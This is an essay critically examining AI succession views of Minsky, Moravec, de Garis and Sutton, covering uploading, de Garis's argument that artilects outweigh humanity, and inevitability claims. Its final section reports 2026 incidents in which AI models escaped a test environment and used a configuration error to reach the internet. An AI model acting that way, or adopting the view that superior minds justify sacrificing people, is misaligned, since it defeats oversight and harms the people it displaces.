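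Minsky thought the copy could run far faster than the original, since events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. At a million times human speed, a mind would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. Even if it learned only two bits in each second of its own time, it would take in the hundred-year total in about 26 minutes of ordinary time.

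A fast chip does not guarantee a fast mind, because a computer might need many steps to imitate what a synapse does in one, and Minsky did not estimate how many. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave ordinary people behind. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a ten-second question would last nearly four months, so anyone who kept their original brain could hardly work alongside it.

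### The robot surgeon

Minsky's offer of replacement is worth having only if the person survives it. Both he and Moravec therefore needed the claim that a person is a pattern and not a particular body. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) called this view "pattern identity" and contrasted it with "body identity". Under body identity, a person is the stuff of a particular human body and survives only as long as that stuff continues, while under pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it. He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

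Moravec had been making similar arguments since high school. Platt reports that when another student said no machine could ever be truly human, Moravec told him to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. He then asked at what point the humanness would disappear.

The 1986 paper's second case is about whether a particular patient survives, rather than whether a machine could be human. The patient lies awake in an operating room beside a computer with no program to run, while a robot surgeon opens the skull. The surgeon examines a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that imitates them, and gives the program the same inputs the neurons receive. It then fits tiny relays around the clump and hands the patient a button that, while held down, switches from the neurons to the program. If the patient notices no difference, the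 surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next. By the end the skull is empty and the patient is running on the computer, having never lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon then installs the computer in a new body of whatever style and colour the patient likes.

The argument is persuasive because each step looks harmless. People lose neurons all the time without becoming somebody else, so replacing a few with working substitutes shouldn't matter either. But harmless steps can add up, as they would if someone pulled out a man's hairs one at a time until he was bald.

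The button is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose doctors gradually replace his brain with silicon chips. The patient goes blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Moravec's patient might likewise say that everything was fine no matter what had happened to their experience, because the program sends the same signals as before to the parts of the brain that control speech.

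A defender of Moravec can answer that Searle's patient is impossible as described. If every remaining neuron receives its usual signals, no part of the brain could notice the blindness and struggle to announce it. That seems right, but the patient's experience might still fade without anyone, including the patient, noticing.

Minsky dismissed this worry. He wrote that philosophers who denied that machines could feel or understand were assuming "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought human minds were resourceful because they represent everything in several ways and switch to another when one fails. Someone who saw a machine do the same would "certainly think it was conscious". That may be true, but an observer's opinion would not tell a patient about to give up their brain whether they will still feel anything afterwards.

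Even if the pattern view is correct, it only defines what would count as survival. *Pattern Identity*, a critique of Moravec hosted by The Anarchist Library, asks what evidence shows that anyone could carry out the transfer. A critic in The New Atlantis likens uploading to a voodoo priest's capture of a soul in a doll. The comparison would not have embarrassed Moravec much. He acknowledged that his view had "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines is in some sense separate from all of them, and he put dualism in the title of his paper.

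### Two people with one past

Moravec also described quicker methods. A matter transmitter might take a traveller apart atom by atom and send a description to a receiver, which would build a duplicate out of local atoms. A believer in body identity would call the transmitter "an execution device". Such methods also face a serious objection. Suppose two receivers pick up the signal. Two people step out, each remembering the journey, and neither has the better claim to be the traveller. They can't both be the traveller, because they are two people and the traveller was one. So having the right pattern isn't enough to make someone the traveller, and it is hard to see why it should be enough when there is only one duplicate.

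Moravec replied that a person is like a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message no matter how many books it appears in. Similarly, two new duplicates are one person in two places, and they become two people only as their experiences diverge. Killing one immediately would destroy nobody, but the loss would grow gradually, and after a year the killing would be murder.

But a person, unlike a sentence, cares what happens to a particular copy. Moravec attributed that concern to "an evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past". His own definition creates a problem. Suppose a surgeon scans someone without harming them, wakes the duplicate and then offers to dispose of the original. By the time the original has heard the offer, the two have had different experiences. They have begun to be two people under Moravec's definition, and disposing of the original would kill one of them.

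The best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. One person can't be identical to two people. But Parfit thought that people who want to survive want someone in the future to continue their memories, intentions and character, and two people can do that as well as one. If the traveller would have survived with one working receiver, a second one can't make the journey fatal.

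This answers the objection about the two receivers, though it may not comfort an original who stays behind. Parfit thought that someone about to die while a replica lived on should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, which many people will find hard to believe. Moravec's slow surgery leaves no original behind, so it gives a living person a better reason for hope than a scan does.

### Why Minsky called Horgan a racist

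The science journalist John Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT in May 1993. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) revises the profile he published thirty years earlier in *The End of Science*. Horgan asked what scientists would have left to explore once they had a final theory of the mind. Minsky replied that there was plenty to do. People might be nearing the limits of what they could understand, he said, but they would soon build machines that were better scientists than they were. Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, and Minsky answered, "You're a racist, in other words."

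Minsky was accusing Horgan of valuing science less because of the kind of being that did it, not of prejudice against any human race. Larry Page of Google later made a similar accusation when he called Elon Musk a speciesist. Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. A former associate of Minsky's had warned him about outrageous remarks, and had asked him not to use any that Minsky didn't repeat three times. "Racist" may have been one of those. But Minsky showed the same attitude in other remarks that day. He went on to call humans "dressed up chimpanzees" and to say that the important thing was "to grow". Earlier he had described LISP programs, which keep a record of their own steps, as "extremely conscious", more so than people. Someone who believed that would naturally see a preference for human scientists as a prejudice.

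Still, the accusation was unfair. Horgan had said only that the science would not be ours, not that machines would do worse science or that their interests counted for less. People can be delighted that their neighbour's daughter has climbed Everest without thinking that they have climbed it themselves. Horgan was wrong if the machine scientists are people who have replaced their brains, because human beings would still be doing the science, but he had a point if they are new minds built in a laboratory.

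### The remark about pets

People often credit Minsky with saying that machines might keep humans as pets. The source appears to be *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The quotation collection *Marvin Minsky* cites the issue of 20 November 1970, page 68.

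In the article the remark is a warning. Darrach had been discussing a computer that ran a country's economy or nuclear defences and rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they gave computers such jobs, and Minsky said he had warned the Pentagon "again and again". A later version of the quotation, in American Heritage (2001), has Minsky say, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets," and gives no source. It adds a deadline and rules out being kept as pets, which was the best outcome Minsky could imagine in 1970 after a loss of control.

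He may not have said even the 1970 version. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, discusses the article, and Minsky believed that Darrach had misquoted him. His complaint is best known in connection with another line from the article, a forecast that a machine would match an average human being within three to eight years. Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, when its main achievement was pushing a block off a platform.

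But short forecasts were not unusual at the time. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* describes early researchers who expected human-level AI within a couple of decades, and cites Moravec's recollection that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years. The remark about pets is best treated as something Darrach reported. If it is genuine, it shows Minsky feared losing control.

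Elsewhere in the article, Minsky seems more relaxed. Darrach asked him whether the human brain was outmoded and whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. Minsky smiled and said, "And why not?" He said the brain was just a computer that happened to be made of meat.

Darrach had hoped that Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, would cheer him up, but Quillian went further. He wanted people and machines to work together without conflict, but if he had to choose a side, he said, "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." If Darrach quoted him correctly, Quillian was ready to side with the machines 17 years before Shannon said he was rooting for them.

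### Survivors and heirs

Minsky didn't think people and machines had to be on opposing sides, so he never said he would take the machines' side. In a 1994 essay, he asked whether machines would replace us, answered that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them", and recommended Moravec's phrase "mind children" instead. He ended the essay by asking whether robots would inherit the Earth and answering, "Yes, but they will be our children."

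"Our children" is an odd description of people who have replaced their own brains. In the first half of the essay, "we" gain new organs, new memories and perhaps immortality. By the time Minsky reaches minds that think a million times faster, "we" are designing new beings, and he asks what they should know at the start, how many of them to make and who should choose their attributes. People who live for ever don't leave an inheritance, so the closing line fits a future in which the readers of *Scientific American* have died and something they built has carried on.

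The difference matters a great deal to anyone now alive. In a merger, a person's life continues in a new form, if the pattern view is true, whereas in a replacement that person dies and someone else takes over. An observer who looked only at the finished civilisation might not be able to tell which had happened. Moravec accepted this and concluded that it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines carried on our heritage alone or together with copies of ourselves, because he expected competition to reshape both until nobody could tell them apart. But even if he was right about the distant future, it still matters to a woman having the surgery whether she survives it.

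Even a successful operation might not preserve the person. Moravec expected converted people to trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's lives and the idea of "you" became fuzzy. Minsky saw the same danger in a smaller case. He told Horgan that he would love to know how Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing the cello, but doubted that he ever could, because he would need all of Ma's memories and by then would have become Ma and stopped being Minsky. Horgan took this as an admission that minds are ultimately irreducible and unknowable. A simpler explanation is that if a person is a pattern, changing the pattern enough will end the person. Improvements could do this too, since a mind with a million years of extra thought might have no more in common with Minsky than Ma does.

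Minsky said very little about people who would not want to convert. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, he was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. He wondered whether such people might be dangerous, since they felt they had little to lose. He also asked how everyone should share the available space, but gave no answer. People who declined to convert would be fully obsolete in a world of much faster minds, however long they lived.

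Minsky belongs with those who welcomed human obsolescence, but he wanted the human body and brain to become obsolete and hoped that the people who had them would not. Moravec's forecast of a takeover does not allow for this distinction. One reason Minsky gave for building smart robots, in a Discover interview about his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), was that someone would have to do the housework and grow the vegetables for an ageing population. He also wanted to "get rid of death". His position is close to the merge that Sam Altman wrote about in 2017, which a person can want without agreeing to die so that machines can take over.

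But he would have gone ahead even without a promise that anyone alive would be converted in time. "We humans are not the end of evolution," he said in the same interview, and he feared that without better minds "our culture could disappear". He ends the 1994 essay by saying that we owe it to all the creatures whose lives and deaths produced the human mind to make sure their work does not go to waste. New minds could fulfil that duty even if none of them had been converted from a person.

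## Greater minds count for more: de Garis

Minsky thought people owed it to their evolutionary ancestors to build better minds. De Garis had the simpler reason that a machine with a vastly greater mind than a human's would matter vastly more. He thought failing to build it would be a worse loss than the end of the human species. It did not matter to him whether such machines were humanity's children, or whether anyone now alive would live on as one of them.

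He took about ten years to commit to this view. In a paper he wrote in 1989, he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom might lead. He expected artilects to make random changes to their own circuits and keep whatever worked, so they might lose any sympathy for humans that their makers had given them. He saw this as a reason for a ban, but he also thought one could argue that humanity had a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and he did not choose between the two. He suggested that the builders could perhaps move to a distant planet and suffer the consequences there, though he saw that the artilects might come back.

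Friends eventually called de Garis a hypocrite for expecting everyone else to take a side when he had not. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), an essay for Ray Kurzweil's website, he wrote that he would find human extinction less of a tragedy than a future without artilects. "This sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms," he added. He gave his reasons most fully in a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, which he published as a book in 2005. His 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, condenses the book and gives more room to people who want to become artilects themselves. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that he retired in 2010 to study and teach mathematics, and that he expected the whole question to be mainstream by 2014.

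### One bit per atom

De Garis estimated the powers of an artilect from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He expected the doubling to continue until about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit of computer memory. IBM researchers stored a bit on one atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory, and ordinary memory chips still use far more atoms per bit. De Garis supposed that an atom storing a bit could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, or a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times a second.

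A brain is far slower. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections to others, and de Garis assumed that a connection carries at most ten bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits a second for the whole brain. An apple contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so a computer of that size would make 10³⁹ switches a second, or 10²³ times the brain's rate. Artilects could be much bigger. In the draft, he imagined one built from an asteroid of 10⁴⁰ atoms, which would make 10⁵⁵ switches a second, or 10³⁹ times the brain's rate.

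Ordinary computing at such densities would produce enough heat to make the machine explode. He therefore relied on reversible computing, which never erases information and so, in principle, doesn't have to give off heat.

De Garis was careless with the arithmetic. The essay gives the asteroid only 10³⁶ atoms, which would yield 10⁵¹ switches a second, but he printed 10⁵⁵. By 2008 he had settled on 10⁵². The error hardly matters, because a rocky asteroid 200 kilometres across would contain something like 10⁴⁴ atoms, far more than he needed.

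It matters much more that de Garis was counting switches, because size and speed do not automatically add up to intelligence, as he admitted. In 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing speed but nowhere near human intelligence. He hoped that molecule-sized robots would explore living brains and find the design that computers lacked.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

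De Garis used the name Cosmists for people who want to build artilects. He gave them six arguments, but the two about the economic and military momentum behind AI are reasons to expect artilects rather than to want them. The others appeal to curiosity, religious feeling, the thrill of building something godlike, and the pettiness of an 80-year life in a universe billions of years old. He also predicted that once the whole world was rich, people would be bored and need a goal.

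De Garis's best argument for the Cosmists is a story about bacteria. An alien with godlike technology visits Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled, and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There will be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most readers will feel that this is a tragedy, even though the larger creatures that did evolve ate bacteria in enormous numbers. De Garis then asks what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth would be. He thought we could no more appreciate it than a mouse could study general relativity.

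Terrans want to forbid artilects, and de Garis argued their case with an expert's knowledge of how someone might build one. He had a computer evolve his neural circuits by producing many variants, testing them, keeping the best and mutating those again, and he usually did not try to find out how the winners worked. He believed that no other method could cope with a brain's quadrillion connections. If he was right, nobody could inspect an artilect and work out how it would treat people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans, would not help, because a later mutation could change any such rule and a clever artilect could delete it. Factory tests might themselves be dangerous if the machine became much more intelligent during them.

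The Terrans therefore conclude that nobody can quantify the risk, and that the only way to eliminate it is not to build artilects. They would also accuse the Cosmists of gambling with other people's lives. Sending the builders into deep space would not answer this complaint, for the reason de Garis had already seen in 1989. The Terrans' case is strong, and a person can accept it without any theory of how much an artilect would be worth.

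Cyborgs would add artificial parts to their own brains until they became artilects. They want to experience having a godlike mind, and some also hope to prevent a conflict, since nobody would need to fight over artilects if everyone became one. Minsky imagined a similar future. De Garis thought it naive because people would convert at different speeds, many would refuse, and those who refused would fear the converts as much as any other machine.

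He also doubted that much of the person would be left. He told Vice that a newborn baby with a grain of sand's worth of atomic circuitry in its brain would no longer be human. In the draft, the grain is sugar, and a mother who adds it has in effect "killed" her baby, because only about a trillionth of its thinking will be human. De Garis imagined enlarging his own mind to the size of an asteroid and could not see what "I" would then mean, since his old self would be lost in it. This thought experiment about Minsky's merger led him to conclude that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and treat it as his child, as in Moravec's idea of mind children.

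But the small human share of the enhanced child's thinking proves less than de Garis supposed. If a human mind needs only 10¹⁶ bits a second, the child could think all of its human thoughts in full using very little of its capacity. Whether the baby survives depends on what happens to those thoughts, not on their share of the total. De Garis had a stronger case when he said that a human face would not reassure the neighbours.

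Kevin Warwick, a cyberneticist at the University of Reading, took the forecast seriously but opposed the outcome. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he warned that machines more intelligent than people could rule them. A strict Terran would still regard him as an enemy, because he wanted humans to keep up by upgrading themselves. In 2002 surgeons connected a nerve in his left arm to a computer through a hundred tiny electrodes.

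### How he predicted a war that kills billions

In the draft, people buy robots that clean, teach and keep them company, and every few years they replace the robots with cleverer ones. Eventually something goes badly wrong, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or military robots escaping control. Governments ban any further increase in machine intelligence, at first in some countries and then everywhere, and the police begin to spy on known Cosmists.

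In de Garis's scenario, a few hundred Cosmists leave Earth, perhaps disguised as an asteroid-mining company or a religious order that lives by mining. They work in secret on artilects and on weapons to defend themselves. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other. By 2008 de Garis had a shorter version, in which the Terrans seize control of a world government and strike first, because the artilects and Cyborgs become harder to defeat with every year they wait. The Cosmists expect this and have prepared for it.

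That incentive to strike early is the most believable part of the story. The rest assumes that a world government, or something close to it, could police every basement on Earth and still lose track of an advanced weapons laboratory. De Garis also compared the stand-off to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had similar reasons to strike first but never did.

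De Garis predicted the number of deaths by extending a trend. In the 2001 essay he said that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century, counting wars, purges and genocides. He said that "extrapolating up the graph" to the weapons of the late twenty-first century gives billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath". In 2008 he put the twentieth-century total at 300 million. The graph in the 2008 paper plots single wars, not whole centuries, and shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second.

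He did not publish his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Between 1815 and 1945, the death toll of the largest war grew by a factor of 50 to 100. At the same rate of growth, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The higher figure is well above the world population the United Nations expects by then.

Three wars are very little evidence for a trend, and de Garis chose which three to include. The Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64) killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, about as many as the First World War, so adding it would remove the rise over the following half-century. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although by his trend a major war in the 2020s would kill more than 500 million. He was right that a war could kill billions, since nuclear weapons could already do that, but his graph is no evidence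 that people will go to war over artilects.

### What an artilect is worth

In the 2001 essay, de Garis wrote that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, or 10³⁶. The draft sometimes gives only a trillion trillion. He did not explain either number, but both are close to his estimates of how many times faster an artilect could switch than a human brain, the larger for an artilect the size of an asteroid and the smaller for one the size of an apple. He seems to have based an artilect's worth on its processing power. Elsewhere in the draft he calculated that a brain makes about 10²⁵ switches in a lifetime of 80 years, so an asteroid-sized artilect could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives every second.

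De Garis's ranking of the two tragedies depends on three assumptions. A being's worth must rise with its mental capacity, without limit. An artilect's capacity must exceed a human's by an enormous factor. And the worth of different beings must add up, so that one very great mind can outweigh any number of lesser ones. If all three hold, a future without artilects is a greater loss than one without people. Verdon and Faggella later made related claims.

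Suppose that an attempt to build an artilect would certainly kill all eight billion people alive, and that its chance of success was one in 10²⁰, roughly the chance of tossing a coin 66 times and getting heads every time. The standard way to assess a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. A prize worth 10³⁶ people, multiplied by a chance of one in 10²⁰, comes to 10¹⁶ people. This is more than a million times the eight billion who would die, so by de Garis's figures we should take the bet. The same would be true for any chance of success above about eight in 10²⁷.

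Human extinction would also prevent future generations. If eight billion people lived in each century for the next billion years, that would be 8 × 10¹⁶ people, enough to make the bet a bad one. But the bet becomes good again if the chance of success improves to one in 10¹⁹. Using his lower figure of a trillion trillion, de Garis would have to refuse both bets, but would still have to sacrifice everyone, including future generations, for a one-in-a-million chance of success.

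Someone could accept this result. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a modest good for certain. His reason is that a person who refuses all such bets must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because the odds are very slightly lower.

However, de Garis asserts without argument that worth has no upper limit, and this is far less obvious than that nobody should kill eight billion people in the hope of getting 66 heads in a row. It is therefore sensible to conclude that something in the reasoning is wrong. The fault can't lie only in the treatment of small probabilities, because de Garis would rank one artilect above all of humanity even if success were certain. A rule against betting on long shots would leave that ranking in place, so the assumptions about worth need examining too.

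### Does worth grow with intelligence?

Most people think killing a chimpanzee is worse than killing a mosquito, apparently because the chimpanzee has a richer mental life. De Garis extended this reasoning to minds greater than ours, and told his readers to think how little they care when they swat a mosquito.

But we do not use such a scale among ourselves. Thomas Jefferson, though a slaveholder, acknowledged in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the master of other people's persons or property. A hospital would not give Newton's life more weight than his gardener's. De Garis tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics", but Singer's views conflict with ranking lives by intelligence. He holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration no matter who has them, so an hour of pain does not matter less because the sufferer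 is less intelligent.

A defender of de Garis could point out that Singer does let mental capacities count in some cases. Singer thinks it is generally worse to kill a being that sees itself as having a future than one that lives from moment to moment, because the first has plans to lose. Humans have plans too, however. An artilect might have grander ones, and would perhaps lose more if it died, but that would not reduce what a human loses by dying.

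Even if greater minds are worth more, their worth need not rise in proportion to their switching speed. Suppose it grew instead with the number of zeros in that speed. A brain would then score 16 and the asteroid 55, so one artilect would be worth about three and a half people. De Garis gave no reason to prefer his scale to this one. The story about the bacteria can't provide one, because it suggests only that larger minds are better, not how much better.

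The enormous factor also has problems. Since 2022 the fastest supercomputers have performed more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second, a hundred times de Garis's figure for the brain. If worth followed processing speed, scrapping one of them would be as bad as killing a hundred people. He would surely have replied that these machines are not intelligent in the way that people are. That is a good reply, but it makes worth depend on intelligence, and he had calculated only speed. IQ tests rank people against one another, so they give no meaning to the claim that something is a trillion times more intelligent than a person.

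It is also unclear whether an artilect would be conscious. De Garis argued that nature turns a pregnant woman's food into a conscious baby, so science could sooner or later do something similar. This is a reasonable argument that conscious machines are possible, but he planned to build artilects by selecting for performance, which might not produce consciousness. I. J. Good valued a society of unconscious machines at zero, and by that standard an unconscious artilect would have no value even if it were the size of an asteroid.

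### Adding up people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more happiness out of everything than anyone else that sacrificing everybody to it would produce the most happiness overall. Nozick meant this as an objection to adding up happiness across people. De Garis recommended building the artilect, a creature much like Nozick's monster.

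Adding up the worth of separate beings obscures who gains and who loses. If artilects kill humanity, eight billion people each lose the only life they have, but no artilect misses out if none is ever built. De Garis had the Cosmists accuse their opponents of "deicide", the killing of gods, but nobody can kill something that never existed.

This reply has limits. Many people think it would be terrible if humanity had no more children, partly because of the lives that would never happen. If those unborn people count for something, it is hard to see why unbuilt artilects should not. But a reason to create someone is rarely a reason to kill someone else to do it. For example, a couple may not murder their neighbour for a larger house, even if they would raise ten happy children in it.

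The same distinction weakens the story about the bacteria. We are glad that larger creatures evolved, but bacteria have no experiences or plans, so they lost nothing they could care about when they were eaten. They also survived as a group, and there are now about 10³⁰ of them. The story makes it plausible that great minds are a good thing to have in the universe. But the Cosmists' choice is so hard because it involves sacrificing people who would object, and the story includes no such sacrifice.

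De Garis might answer that this is just the human view, and that an artilect would find our objections as trivial as we would find a bacterium's. Perhaps it would, but unlike a bacterium, a person can object, and not wanting to die is a very good objection, whatever a more intelligent being thinks of it.

### A scientist's religion

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books about intelligent machines take their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson summarise the pattern in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019). Believers divide the universe into mind and body, and feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious world of computation to replace this one, and expect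 human beings to enter it by uploading their minds. Geraci and Robinson trace the movement mainly to Moravec and Kurzweil, and list *The Artilect War* among the side contributions.

Much of the book fits Geraci's pattern. De Garis was disgusted by the "puny" human brain and its short life, and he looked forward to immortal beings who would explore the universe. His final war between two irreconcilable camps is closer to Revelation than anything in Moravec. But the faithful in Revelation are saved, and de Garis offered most Cosmists no salvation. They might well die in the war or be killed by the artilects, and the future would belong to the god they had built. In Geraci's pattern, uploading and enhancement serve as salvation, but de Garis saw them as a roundabout way of being replaced.

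De Garis was open about the religious character that Geraci sees in Cosmism. He called it "a scientist's religion" and wrote that he was deeply moved on the day he thought of it. He dismissed miracles and an afterlife, but several of his friends were dying, his second wife had recently died of lung cancer, and he wanted something to worship that science did not rule out. He compared the artilect to a pyramid, a monument to leave behind.

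The religious pattern in de Garis's predictions is no evidence against them, since a forecast can resemble scripture and still come true. The pattern may help explain why he never argued for the worth of artilects. He regarded them as gods from the start, and worshippers do not usually feel the need to prove that a god matters more than a human.

### "I'm both"

De Garis both worshipped the artilects and feared them. When he asked himself in the 2001 essay whether he was a Cosmist or a Terran, he answered, "I'm both." In the draft he described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He would lie awake admiring what the artilects might do, fall asleep, and wake in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asked in print whether his own work would make him a worse monster than Hitler.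 He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain, but not as the "father of gigadeath".

His audiences seemed to share the conflict. At the end of his talks he asked them to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the artilects would wipe it out. He expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually close to half did. At first he suspected that people were voting more or less at random because the ideas were new to them. He made the Terran case more vivid in later talks, but the vote stayed near the middle. These votes are weak evidence of what people would choose if the decision were real, because people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical and their votes had no consequences.

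De Garis also distanced himself from the most ruthless Cosmists. He predicted that some of their leaders would trade a billion human lives for one artilect, but insisted that he could never say such a thing calmly. He asked himself whether he would continue his research if he were certain it would lead to billions of deaths. He wrote that the "cold Cosmist side" of him would go ahead, but that his human side found the idea totally repulsive. He expected to have to live with the dilemma.

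If de Garis had believed his own figures, he would not have had a dilemma. A few billion deaths, set against a gain of 10³⁶ human beings, would be a smaller loss than one grain of sand from all the beaches on Earth. His horror may also have been a judgement, and a better one than the calculation. He might have replied that his judgement was sound and his feelings had failed to keep up with it, since he described the conflict as one between his head and his heart.

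## The claim that nobody can stop it

De Garis had a dilemma only because he thought the decision was still open. If AI succession is inevitable, asking whether it would be good may seem pointless. Moravec, de Garis and Sutton all thought progress towards superhuman machines would be hard or impossible to stop, but they disagreed about how much people could still decide.

Moravec told Platt in 1995 that progress is "inflicted on people" just as evolution is (the passage is in Elon University's database of predictions). He also wanted to "give people a choice" about buying each new household robot. The two remarks are compatible, because someone can refuse to own a car and still have to live in a city built for cars. But Moravec also relied on governments to tax the robot corporations and control them by law, and he didn't explain why governments strong enough to do that couldn't limit what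 the corporations built.

De Garis wrote in his 2001 draft that new technologies would let humanity build godlike machines "if it chooses", but also that their rise "seems unstoppable". He didn't expect a global state with a global police force in the next few decades, and he thought the United States and China were such rivals that neither would let the other build cleverer robot soldiers. But he allowed for one exception, a mass political movement to block the technology. The war he predicted depends on that exception, because the Terrans would have little reason to fight if they thought the machines couldn't be stopped.

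Sutton allowed for no exception.

### Sutton's four steps

In September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view that dominates, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
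2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton said these things "seem clear and sure to happen". His conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AIs, so Minsky's future, in which people turn themselves into machines, would fulfil it just as well as Moravec's. The conclusion has no date. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, a report on a 2025 talk by Sutton, he had put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

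The claim that researchers will figure out intelligence is plausible, since brains show that intelligence is physically possible, but the argument doesn't depend on it. De Garis evolved circuits he didn't understand, and someone might build a superintelligence the same way. Sutton told Patel that AI would be "intelligence that we do understand", unlike children, whom people can make without knowing how their minds work. If developers reach superintelligence without that understanding, Sutton's forecast will come true, but he will have lost one of his reasons for welcoming it.

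The argument depends mostly on its first and last claims. If nobody is in charge of the world, nobody can order every researcher to stop, and if greater intelligence always leads to power, the machines researchers build will end up in control.

### Agreements without a world government

Sutton is right that there is no world government, but countries have agreed to restrain themselves without one, and without settling their other disagreements. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on almost everything about how the world should be run, yet they negotiated treaties that let each side inspect the other's missiles. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Every member of the United Nations has also joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

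Other agreements have failed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way, and its members would be strongly tempted to cheat if they expected the winner to dominate everyone else. Inspectors would have one advantage, because training the most capable models currently takes huge data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. This advantage may shrink as researchers learn to do more with less computing power.

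Sutton's claim is more plausible if he means that no agreement can last for ever. A permanent ban would have to survive every later government, war and fall in the price of computers. But an agreement that held for fifty years would matter to almost everyone now alive, even if it then failed.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection to this kind of argument. He was answering *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They argued that people will develop any technology that gives a large enough advantage, whatever anyone decides. Kulveit objected that such determinism "completely denies agency", including the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He conceded that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he thought it was becoming more so. He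 also suspected that people who had staked their careers on automation would work hard not to see that there was a choice.

Unlike his suspicion about motives, his point about agency bears on whether the founders are right, because a forecast of what people will do has to account for how they respond to forecasts. If enough politicians believe that no agreement is possible, none of them will propose one, which will help make the belief true. The best reply to Kulveit is that humanity may need centuries to learn to act as one, while superintelligence could arrive in decades or sooner. But a few governments and companies can agree to slow down before humanity learns to act as one in general.

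### Braking in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. An unreleased model had escaped its closed test environment. In September OpenAI again paused training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it resumed training on 1 October, once it had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out.

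On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", where developers had to slow down as well as steer carefully. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

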